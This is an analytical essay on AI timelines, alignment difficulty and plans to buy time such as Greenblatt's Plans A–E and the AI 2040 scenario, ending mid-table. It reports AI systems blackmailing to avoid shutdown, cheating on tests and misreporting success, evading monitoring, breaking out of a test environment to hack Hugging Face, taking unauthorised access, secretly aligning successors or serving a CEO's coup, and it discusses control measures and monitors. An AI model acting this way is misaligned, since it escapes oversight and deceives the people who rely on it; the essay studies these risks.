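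Kokotajlo had given probabilities a few years earlier. In *Forecasting thread*, Lifland (2022) asked forum users how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe if AGI arrived in various periods. The answers below include those of Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and Quintin Pope, a researcher who is optimistic about alignment.

| Forecaster | AGI in 2025–2030 | 2030–2040 | 2040–2060 | After 2060 |
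|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka | 92% | 89% | 87% | No answer |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Lifland | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% |
| Greenblatt | 53% | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| Pope | 6% | 5% | 4% | 4% |

Moving AGI from 2027 to 2032 lowers Kokotajlo's estimate of the risk by 15 percentage points, Greenblatt's by 12 and Lifland's by five. It hardly changes Habryka's or Pope's, though the two disagree completely about the danger. Kokotajlo's estimate drops more after 2040. These answers confirm that his pessimism depends on the date, but his 75% estimate for the 2030s is still very high. The question also didn't define AGI, and Kokotajlo may have changed his mind by 2025.

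Lifland explained why he thought the date made only a moderate difference. He gave humanity about a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Ten percentage points came from the possibility that alignment is fairly easy, in which case timing hardly matters. Another 20 came from researchers solving a hard problem without much help from governments, and he thought extra time would help most there because the field could grow. The last 20 came from hard research combined with a slowdown. He was unsure whether a later arrival would help with that, because the companies in the lead by then might not care about alignment at all.

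By September 2025, Kokotajlo was giving a later year for AGI than the 2027 in the scenario's title. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* (2025), he argued that AGI could arrive by 2029, but he still described a race between the US and China that could end with misaligned AI taking over.

### Aligned AI in the wrong hands

More time for alignment would not prevent someone from misusing an aligned AI. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) replaces the AI's unintended goals in *AI 2027* with goals that one person secretly intended.

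In this scenario, OpenBrain's CEO fears that the government will push him aside. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of its conversations. Claiming to be investigating spies, he persuades a few employees to give him the access he needs to switch off monitoring. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain the company's AI systems to be secretly loyal to him. The government later sets up a committee to oversee the company, but Agent-4 already serves the CEO and makes sure its successor does too.

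The AI Futures Project's team gave probabilities of between 2% and 20% that a CEO would use AI to become dictator, if AI itself did not take over. Its scenario of such a takeover uses the dates of *AI 2027*, but the team wrote that the core dynamics should carry over to other timelines and takeoff speeds. The scenario requires alignment methods that work, no reliable way for others to check an AI's goals, and a power-hungry CEO whose company is well ahead of its rivals, all of which could be present in 2032.

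A later date could even make such a coup more likely by making alignment more likely to succeed. Suppose a delay cuts the risk of AI takeover from 70% to 40%, while the chance of a CEO dictatorship if AI does not take over stays at 10%. The overall chance of dictatorship then rises from 3% to 6%. The delay still lowers the combined risk from 73% to 46%, a drop of 27 percentage points, compared with 30 for takeover alone.

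The effect of a delay also depends on its cause. The AI Futures Project thinks a CEO takeover is less likely if alignment is so hard that solving it requires a government-led slowdown, because officials would then be watching what happens inside the companies. A delay caused only by slow research would not require this oversight.

Forethought also considered how good the future would be if AI did not take over. Two of its researchers made rough estimates, and both rated the future highest if AI research was fully automated in 2035. Their values for 2035 were 29% and 54% higher than for 2027, mainly because they thought a tiny group was more likely to seize power if AI came early. They gave lower values to 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments might have more influence by then. Forethought cautioned that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put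 2027 first. The estimates therefore don't establish which date is best, but they show why a later date isn't necessarily better just because it lowers the risk of takeover.

### Planning without knowing the date

Some people plan by working back from an early date. Someone in 2021 who gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, and a 50% chance by 2051, might treat 2036 as the deadline. If they allowed five years to put an alignment solution into practice, and five more for overruns, they would need to find the solution by 2026, 25 years before their median date.

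Supporters of planning for early dates argue that an early arrival of AI is more dangerous and that fewer people are ready for it. They also argue that it is easier to plan for, because the world will have changed less, and that work done for an early arrival often remains useful if AI takes longer, while a ten-year project is little help if AI arrives in two.

By late 2026, however, working back from an early date gives a deadline that has already passed. In August, Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027. If putting a solution into practice takes even a year, researchers would have needed to find it by January 2026 to be ready for that date. The remaining options are to use existing methods or try to gain more time.

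Another approach gives more weight to the futures in which people succeed. In the first worked example of the two-date model, AI had a one-in-five chance of not arriving until 2040, but nearly half of the cases in which alignment was ready had that arrival date. One person who reasoned this way gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving within 20 years but planned for about 30 years ahead.

This reasoning can mislead because a high chance of success does not mean extra effort makes much difference. A project that would raise the chance of success by five percentage points in 2028 but by only one in 2040 does far more good by preparing for 2028. The person planning for 30 years ahead also did not see the later date as a reason to relax. In most of the successful futures they imagined, people had gained at least five years by agreeing to hold off or by using a limited AI to help negotiate a delay, and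 someone would have to start working on that soon.

Forethought's advice depends on what a person has to offer. It suggests that researchers and policymakers who already know the field focus on early arrival when working to prevent AI takeover, because they can start at once. Funders may do better to plan for dates closer to 2035, because new organisations need time before they can spend large sums well. For work on other problems, such as preventing a small group from seizing power, Forethought tentatively favours planning for arrival in ten years or more. That work is valuable only if AI does not take over, and Forethought thinks takeover is less likely if AI arrives later.

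Mowshowitz argued in November 2026 that a plan has to work for more than one date. On this view, a plan is bad if it assumes that superintelligence will not arrive in 2027, or if it assumes that the crucial events will happen that year and has no fallback. Mowshowitz put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 somewhat below 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project did, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

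This is a demanding test. Mowshowitz had not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027, so a plan that prepares for 2027 has to include some way of gaining time. It also has to keep some money and credibility in reserve in case superintelligence arrives later. Better security and monitoring at AI companies would be useful in either case. A five-year training programme for new researchers would probably finish too late for 2027, but without such programmes there might be too few researchers in 2035.

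Long projects can still be worthwhile when the date is uncertain. If there is a one-in-five chance that AI arrives before a project pays off, the project keeps about 80% of its expected value. The loss is much larger for someone who thinks a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and everything will change soon afterwards.

### If 2028 is uneventful

In mid-2025, the online essay *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people worried about AI should pause and rethink their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 felt basically the same as it did in 2025. The essay suggested that some of the fear might have emotional causes, which would make disaster seem imminent no matter how much time passed. It called the proposal a kind of "collective emotional stop loss order", after the instruction investors give in advance to sell a falling share.

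Choosing a date in advance is sensible, because people can otherwise explain away every failed prediction. But Habryka replied that 2028 was the wrong date. He said most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI would most likely arrive between about 2032 and 2037, and few expected anything terrible to happen by 2028.

The more probability a forecast gave to a SAR arriving before 2028, the more it should count against the forecast if none does. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two forecasters, one who puts that probability at 60% and one who puts it at 5%. If no SAR arrives before 2028, the weight on the first forecaster should fall from 50% to about 30%. If that forecaster had said 20% instead, the weight should fall only to about 46%.

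If no SAR exists by January 2028, that would therefore be strong evidence against the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts, which put the chance of one arriving during 2027 above 50%. It would be weaker evidence against Lifland's August 2026 forecast, in which his median for an Automated Coder was January 2030, and very weak evidence against forecasts centred on the mid-2030s. If governments or companies had deliberately slowed AI in the meantime, it would be only weak evidence even against the November forecasts, because they assumed no deliberate slowdown.

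How life feels is a poor test. At 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, takeoff would only just have started by January 2028, and life could still seem normal to most people. AI's abilities have also changed a great deal since the essay appeared. A better test would be whether AI had automated coding or research inside the leading companies, and whether progress there was still accelerating. In the discussion of the essay, one participant suggested that 2032 or 2034 would be a better time to reconsider, because the effects of slower growth in computing power should be visible by then.

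An uneventful 2028 would also provide little evidence about whether alignment is hard. If AI is still too weak to take over, the lack of a takeover does not indicate what a stronger system would do.

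## Researchers who revised their view of alignment

Experience with AI models has changed some researchers' minds about alignment. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. A month earlier, Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reported both.

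Dalrymple's estimate fell by nearly 40 percentage points. By comparison, Kokotajlo's 2022 estimate of the risk was 15 points lower if AGI arrived in 2032 instead of 2027. Dalrymple's new figure also assumes that researchers make no further progress on alignment. Someone who thinks today's methods are already that good has little reason to hope that AGI arrives later, because more research could remove only the small risk that remains. Even so, as Transformer pointed out, a 5% chance of extinction is higher than some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined.

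### Values learned from text

In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Yann LeCun and other leading AI researchers debated whether AI could ever learn to understand human values. At the time, many of the most impressive systems learned only by trial and error in simulated worlds. Today's models, as Forethought noted, pick up an understanding of those values during pretraining, when they learn to predict human writing. Anthropic relies on this understanding when it trains its model Claude to follow a written constitution, which can work only if Claude already knows what words like "harmless" mean.

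In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso added evidence from experiments. In one, a model played a stock trader whose colleagues pressed it for profits and mentioned a secret merger, and the model bought the shares. It almost never did so when the instructions strongly discouraged such trades, and almost always did when they encouraged them. Garriga-Alonso concluded that the model was trying to do what people wanted and had misjudged what that was. In another experiment, researchers trained a lie detector on a model's internal activity and then rewarded the model for passing it. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. Garriga-Alonso was surprised that this worked so easily, because the model might have learned to fool the detector instead.

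Both results come from models whose behaviour people can check. They show that current models understand what people want and mostly follow clear instructions, but not that this will last through much more training for success at long tasks. Agent-3 in *AI 2027* also starts out with the character of a helpful and honest assistant and gradually loses it. Models that are easy to steer can also be steered toward harm. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable.

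### Room to fail and try again

Garriga-Alonso's other main reason for optimism is that developers can learn from their mistakes, as engineers do when a bridge falls down. After the chatbot Grok 4 called itself "MechaHitler", for example, developers knew what to avoid next time. This works only if people survive each failure. Garriga-Alonso thinks they will, because no new model will be far enough ahead of the others to seize power. He argues that models are too expensive for that, that they improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress has been very smooth. He expects AI to take 5 to 20 years to pass through the range of human intelligence.

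His optimism about alignment therefore depends on a belief about takeoff. Suppose a developer needs three months to notice a fault, find its cause and train a corrected model. Ten years would allow 40 attempts, while the twelve months in *AI 2027* would allow four, and the ten weeks its writers thought possible would end before the first correction. AI could make each attempt faster, but some faults appear only after people have used a model for a while.

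Fewer attempts also mean a bigger jump in ability between one model and the next. That matters because Garriga-Alonso wants to use each aligned model to help supervise its slightly smarter successor. He compares this to a proof by induction, with the existing model Claude 3 Opus as the first case. He also cites an experiment in which people with little expertise, helped by AI, managed to supervise a stronger, misaligned model. But the experiment tested only one step, and a chain of steps could still go wrong if each model's values differed slightly from the last one's.

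Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods for weaknesses, discussed this plan with Garriga-Alonso online. Hubinger agreed that it was the main hope and that no single new model was likely to be able to take over the world. But he argued that a misaligned model that helped design its successor could align that successor to itself and leave the takeover to a later, smarter system, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Developers might then see several models in a row pass their tests without realising that they had already let a misaligned model shape its successor.

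Hubinger also argued that each step would be harder than the last because AI's abilities grow exponentially. Another participant replied that this depends on the measure. Time horizons have grown exponentially, but scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen in roughly a straight line. The reply is a good one, but neither of these measures how hard it is for one model to supervise the next. The participant did expect progress to accelerate later. If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, developers there already have about half as long to learn from each level of ability.

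### What current models cannot test

Leike is more optimistic about alignment than he has ever been, but he does not think the problem is solved. In 2025, developers greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Several of the resulting models lied or cheated on programming tests, and Leike was worried enough to write a memo to his colleagues. He later admitted that the memo seemed mistaken in hindsight.

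Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, described how Anthropic's models had become better aligned. Anthropic measures alignment mainly by having one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third judges the result. On this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May. Fairly simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. Leike considered whether the models had merely learned to recognise tests. When Anthropic removed some data that had made Opus 4.5 more suspicious that it was being tested, the model became less suspicious and also less misaligned. His best guess was that recognising tests played only a minor part in the improvement.

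All this depends on people being able to understand what a model produces. Leike calls this doing alignment "on easy mode". Once models do things people cannot follow, improving them would be like trying to raise a score on a test nobody can read or fully trust. Leike's team spent much of 2025 studying how to supervise AI on difficult tasks with no clear right answer, but made little progress and was not sure why.

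Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, made a similar argument. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned, but he does not count this as much evidence about systems smarter than people, because researchers have hardly met the problems that would make those systems difficult. Early in 2024 he had listed three ways in which training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model, and in late 2025 he went back over them:

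| Possible source of misalignment | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone gives a model bad goals | 5–10% | Less likely than before, at 1–5% |
| Later training brings out a misaligned character that the model learned from text | 10–15% | It has happened, but so far only with characters that are easy to detect |
| Heavy training on long, real-world tasks rewards gaining power and resources | 20–25% | Developers have barely begun this kind of training |

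Hubinger also became more optimistic, but mainly about the danger he had always thought least likely. He and Garriga-Alonso disagree most about training models on long tasks. A model that learns to run a business for profit, for example, gets better results by acquiring money and influence and by avoiding being shut down. Garriga-Alonso expects that a model that has already learned to accept correction will go on accepting it. Hubinger replied that if only models that seek power get high scores, this earlier learning will not help much. The answer probably depends on how much of this training developers do, and they have strong commercial reasons to do a lot.

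Russell and Greenblatt accept that people could solve alignment but doubt that companies will do enough without outside pressure. Russell wants regulation because he thinks AI systems would have to be millions of times safer to meet the standards people expect of nuclear reactors. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try.

### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah's scale of alignment difficulty runs from "trivial" to "impossible", with the steam engine and the Apollo program in between. A person's view is a spread of probability along this scale, which helps explain why the same evidence affects people so differently. Hubinger expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away faults they can easily detect, a problem he places between "trivial" and the steam engine. But he thinks alignment could very well be as hard as Apollo, and that the evidence so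 far does little to rule this out.

Good behaviour from today's models is evidence that alignment is easy only if that behaviour would be less likely if alignment were hard. Suppose someone gives the steam-engine and Apollo cases a 50% chance each. If models like today's had a 90% chance of appearing in the steam-engine case and a 70% chance in the Apollo case, seeing them would raise the probability of the steam-engine case only to 56%. Lowering the probability of extinction from 45% to 6.5% (the midpoints of Dalrymple's two ranges) would require evidence about 12 times as likely in a world where AI does not cause extinction as in one where it does. Hubinger does not think researchers have seen evidence that strong, because he would expect models at this level to be manageable in either case.

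*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* estimates that steam-engine safety took 15,000–30,000 person-years of work, and rocketry up to the end of Apollo about 3.5 million. It puts the work done on alignment so far at 3,600–27,000 person-years, with a central estimate of 10,000. The author guessed that researchers were 10–20% of the way to a solution. Using the central estimate, solving alignment would take 50,000–100,000 person-years in total, several times as much as steam-engine safety but a few per cent of the rocketry total. The percentage is a personal judgement, though, and someone who thinks alignment needs an idea nobody has had yet would say that the work so far doesn't show how much remains.

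The writer Michael Dickens objected to Hubinger's confidence about the easier end of the scale. He asks readers to imagine building a steam-powered vehicle in 1765, with only steam pumps to learn from, and dying if they get it wrong. Thomas Savery had patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. It had no brakes, since pumps had never needed any, and Cugnot is said to have crashed it into a wall. Steam engineers solved their problem over about two centuries of explosions and repairs, but an equally easy problem could still kill people who had to solve it on the first attempt.

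Dickens describes a company that aligns an AI almost powerful enough to be dangerous and then scales it up to superintelligence. The company's alignment methods fail on the new system. A little more work would have fixed them, but the system is smart enough to pass the tests and escape before anyone does that work. In another example, the company knows how to align a superintelligence, but doing so takes time, and it goes ahead without finishing because it fears a rival.

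A reader suggested that the first example rests on a misunderstanding of the scale, because alignment is by definition harder than the steam engine if methods that work on weaker systems fail on superintelligence and nobody gets another chance. That seems right if the scale measures the total difficulty of getting a safe result. If it measures only the amount of work, as another reader understood it, Dickens's point holds, because even a small job can take longer than the time available. Either way, the objection does not affect the example of the company that skips work it knows how to do.

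Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, partly because of competitive pressure among AI companies. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that this pressure leads every leading company to spend too little on safety, since the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, wrote that the company looks great to people who think the alignment problems are hard but solvable with its methods, while the outlook for every developer is grim to people who think the problems go well beyond those methods.

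### When AI speeds up both kinds of research

Leike, Hubinger and Garriga-Alonso all want AI to do much of the remaining alignment research. Leike thinks people only need to align an AI that is as good at this research as they are, and that it can then work out how to align superintelligence. But that AI would probably also speed up research on making AI more capable.

Suppose that at the 2026 pace, researchers are six years away from building AI that could take over and nine years away from being able to align it. If AI makes both kinds of research three times as fast, those times shrink to two and three years, but researchers will still have done only two-thirds of the alignment work when the dangerous system arrives.

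| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of alignment research | Dangerous AI arrives after | Alignment is ready after | Alignment work done when dangerous AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6 years | 9 years | 67% |
| 3 times | 3 times | 2 years | 3 years | 67% |
| 3 times | 6 times | 2 years | 1.5 years | 100% |
| 6 times | 3 times | 1 year | 3 years | 33% |

In this example, there is 1.5 times as much alignment work left as capability work, so alignment comes first only if AI speeds it up more than 1.5 times as much as it speeds up capability research. If someone thinks equal amounts of work remain, alignment needs only a slightly larger speedup than capability research, but if they think 60 years of alignment work remain, it needs one ten times as large.

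An equal speed-up can also make matters worse if some of the work has to happen at human speed. If people spend one of the nine years reading results and arguing about them, and AI triples the pace of everything else, alignment takes three years and eight months instead of three years. Governments would also have less time to write laws, and companies would have less time to improve their security.

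### Why the speed-ups might differ

The most important difference is probably how easily researchers can check results. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike argued that judging alignment research is easier than producing it, so people could hand much of the work to AI and check the results. By 2026 he could point to several areas where researchers had found ways to measure success. For example, they can train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements and measure how much of its full ability the strong model shows. They can also count how often an automated attacker gets past a company's safeguards. AI can try thousands of ideas on problems like these.

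Choosing which problems matter, or judging whether an argument about superintelligence is sound, is harder to measure. Leike suggested letting automated researchers try many things, keeping the most interesting results and asking for repeated replications. A reader of his essay objected that human science corrects its errors because different people make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same mistake and approve it. A research project also requires such judgements throughout, from designing the code to choosing what to plot, so nobody could check each one separately. Capability research involves judgement too, but a disappointing score usually reveals a bad decision.

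The division of people and computing power between alignment and capabilities also matters. By one rough count from 2023, there were about 300 full-time alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. AI could make that imbalance less important, because a company could assign most of the AI systems that do its research to alignment at any time. But companies have not divided their human staff that way, and one that did so with its AI would risk falling behind its competitors. More capable AI systems are also better researchers, which speeds up capability research further, while progress on alignment reinforces itself less strongly.

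Alignment research may need less computing power than the search for better algorithms, in which case extra labour would speed it up more. In Cotra's simple model, where labour counts for half of the search for better algorithms, nine times as much labour makes that search three times as fast. If labour counted for three-quarters of alignment research, the same increase would make it about 5.2 times as fast. This speed-up is 1.7 times the one for algorithms, which is just enough for alignment to come first in the example above. But nobody has measured these shares, and some alignment experiments need as much computing power as other research on large models.

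Trust also limits the speed-up. Hubinger worries that a misaligned AI could ruin a safety experiment by changing a plus sign to a minus, which would take so little thought that its written reasoning might not reveal the sabotage. People could guard against this by checking everything, but if checking takes a fifth as long as the research used to take, alignment research can go at most five times as fast, however quick the AI is. Another participant in the discussion thought that cross-checks and staged opportunities for sabotage would force a dishonest AI to plan carefully, which would make it easier to catch.

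Hubinger supports handing alignment research to AI but does not want people to wait for it. They might have to solve some of the hard problems before they can trust AI to solve them. They also need to work on those problems to know what to ask for and how to judge the answers. If companies are racing, there may be too little time to leave everything to the end. Leike is less worried about trusting the first AIs that do alignment research, since people will be able to follow work at their own level in their own field, but he shares the concern about time.

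### Evidence from late 2026

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

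These results support Leike's view that developers can greatly reduce misbehaviour they can detect. Some of the most capable models cheated least, so cheating does not simply increase with ability. But a rate of 0.8% is still high for systems that work on a large scale. If each run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs would be about 55%. The test also counts only the cheating that Gray Swan recognises, and recognising it becomes harder when systems are smarter than people.

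How often models misbehave also depends on the type of task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five leading models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). This counts against Garriga-Alonso, who had cited models' willingness to admit to cheating as a reason for optimism. In ordinary use, the rates seem to be fairly low. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresenting success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions.

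In the most serious incident that OpenAI has published, which happened during its own testing in July 2026, a group of its agents broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, reported that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. In a fourth, during testing by the UK institute, one took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributed the Claude incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

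Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these tests, so the incidents cannot be used to estimate how often the same thing would happen in normal use. They do show that a model can perform well on most tasks and still occasionally cause serious harm. They also look more like the danger from long tasks that Hubinger described than the misbehaviour he had seen by late 2025, although an agent could break into a system to find test answers without having any lasting desire for power.

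Garriga-Alonso could reply that people noticed the incidents, survived them and changed their practices, as he predicted. Anthropic has since improved its containment and monitoring. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. The incidents cannot settle this disagreement, because a system much smarter than people might leave no evidence or be impossible to stop once people detected it.

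On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, explained why it had changed its priorities. The team had mainly aimed to understand models' mechanisms completely, but Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

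Anthropic's team was partly responding to a decline in how much of its models' reasoning people can see. Its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. This weakens one of Garriga-Alonso's arguments. He had pointed out that people can read current models' reasoning, and that it is mostly honest, in response to the objection that these models are simply too weak to take over.

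Researchers have made progress on reading models' internal activity instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Hubinger has argued that this kind of monitoring could keep working as models improve, because a smarter model will be better at acting aligned but not necessarily better at hiding its thoughts. However, the training does not directly reward true descriptions, so researchers have to confirm them by other means. Nobody has been able to try the method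 on a superhuman system.

Under the new priorities, research that pays off in 6 to 18 months would be ready for use between June 2027 and June 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. If they are right, some of this work would come too late to help people supervise the first one.

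## Plans that buy time for alignment

If alignment research is going to finish too late, people can try to speed it up or delay the AI that needs it. Most of the forecasts so far assume that AI will arrive as soon as companies can build it, but under a plan, people partly choose the date. A successful delay moves probability towards later arrival dates in the two-date formula. Putting more people and computing power to work on alignment can also raise the chance that it is ready by any given date.

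In an earlier model, avoiding catastrophe depends on technical alignment, careful deployment decisions, and coordination between developers. Strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. If developers agree to wait, for example, an alignment method that needs three more years of work can still be ready in time. But waiting does not make a misaligned superintelligence safe, so coordination helps only if people use the time to finish the technical work or are willing to wait indefinitely.

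### Greenblatt's five plans

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, described five situations that differ in how much political will there is to reduce the risk of AI takeover. With more political will, developers have more time to work on safety before they hand AI research over to AI systems. Charbel Raphael, who commented on the plans, multiplied the takeover risk in each situation by the probability of being in it:

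| Plan | Time and resources for safety | Takeover risk | Probability | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ten years and heavy investment, through strong international cooperation | 7% | 5% | 0.35 points |
| B | A lead of one to three years, which the US government secures | 13% | 10% | 1.3 points |
| C | The leading company's own lead of two to nine months | 20% | 25% | 5 points |
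| D | A small team inside a company, with limited computing power | 45% | 45% | 20.25 points |
| E | Almost none | 75% | 15% | 11.25 points |

The overall risk is about 38%. Plan D accounts for more than half of it, because it is both the most likely situation and a dangerous one. Plans A, B and C together have a 40% probability but account for only about 17% of the risk.

Greenblatt thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. The technical problem is the same in all five situations, yet the risk is more than ten times as high under Plan E as under Plan A. Extra effort reduces the risk most where people are doing least. Going from E to D lowers it by 30 percentage points, and going from D to C lowers it by 25. Going from C to A, which provides ten years instead of a few months, lowers it by only 13. Greenblatt concluded that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, which makes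 the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important.

Charbel Raphael objected that Plan B neglects China, since the US cannot spend years on safety if a Chinese competitor is close behind. Greenblatt replied briefly, mentioning sabotage of Chinese AI companies. Charbel Raphael then asked the AI model Claude to re-estimate the risk under Plan B, and it gave about 27% instead of 13%. Claude's estimate is weak evidence, and using it would raise the overall risk by only 1.4 percentage points. The objection matters more if it also applies to Plan C, where a single company has to give up its lead.

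### The deal in AI 2040

Greenblatt also co-wrote AI 2040, which works out a version of Plan A year by year. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the US and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

The US president proposes the deal in 2029 and China accepts. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the writers found this plausible because China has similar worries about losing control of AI. They also thought that because China is behind, an enforced tie is better for it than the likely result of the race.

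The deal's terms in the first year are crude. Both sides stop all new training runs but let companies keep running existing models for customers, as Hamamoto (2026) recounts in *What Is AI 2040?*. Chip factories and the owners of large data centres declare their sales and purchases, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of that year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

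Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments prevent the very fast progress that comes from letting AI automate AI research. Developers publish almost everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. With research public and progress slower, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.

The fourth principle is that the build-up of chips must be reversible. In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that companies would keep adding chips during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, they would race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before. The story therefore has the US build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily destroy or seize them. The writers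 call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

### How the decade is spent

From 2030 to 2035, the two governments gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. They push companies to improve AI by adding computing power rather than by inventing new algorithms, because a new algorithm, unlike a data centre, cannot be switched off once it is known. Kokotajlo also thinks a bigger model of a familiar kind is only slightly more dangerous than its predecessor, whereas the methods that kept earlier models safe might not work on a new design.

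In 2035, AI matches top human experts in every field, and the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities. Because the plan does not assume that these systems are aligned, it relies at first on control, which means security measures that would stop even a misaligned AI from doing serious harm. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Monitors can still read the models' reasoning, because developers have no reason to race towards models that reason in ways people cannot read. The governments pause at this level because these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

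Researchers then use the controlled systems to produce ones they can trust to do alignment research honestly. Alexander imagines these systems putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, they replace today's neural networks with a kind of AI that people can prove things about. Regulators begin to loosen the limits in 2040, but they could wait much longer if alignment were still unsolved.

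Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years. Most of the decade's value for alignment therefore comes after 2035 and depends on getting honest work from AI systems that people do not yet trust.

Each year of a late pause also allows more research. In the earlier example, at the 2026 pace, dangerous AI was six years away and alignment was nine. A pause now would have to last three years to close that gap. If AI had tripled the pace of both kinds of research, a one-year pause would be enough, as long as it stopped only capabilities research. But people would be pausing much closer to a system they could not control.

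AI 2040's alignment roadmap, which describes itself as a very rough draft, applies the same reasoning to Plan C, in which a single company has a lead of 1 to 12 months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the company keeps improving its AI until the AI is capable of taking over both AI research and safety research. It then spends most of its lead making the AI trustworthy enough to do so, a step for which Plan A allows years, and keeps a little time in reserve for the AI to align its successors. The company could pause earlier if its control measures might fail before the AI is that capable. But the roadmap says the overall risk is probably lowest if the company accepts some danger of losing control and saves more time for making the AI trustworthy. Even if the company followed this advice, the roadmap says, an AI takeover would arguably be more likely than not.

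Alexander gave several reasons for not waiting much longer than a decade or two. Agreements can break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons expired in 2026. A hidden project might eventually catch up. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so training a dangerous AI may one day take only the equipment of a university laboratory, and inspectors could not find every such machine. A longer wait also leaves more time for other disasters, such as engineered pandemics.

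### Comparing the plans

AI 2040 also describes the alternatives to Plan A. They share letters with Greenblatt's plans but do not match them exactly. Futures in which people misuse AI they control also count against a plan in the "great future" column. Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the US attempted it from early 2029, and five of the authors gave odds that it would happen. Takeoff here means the period from an Automated Coder to AI capable of taking over.

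| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown by international deal | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
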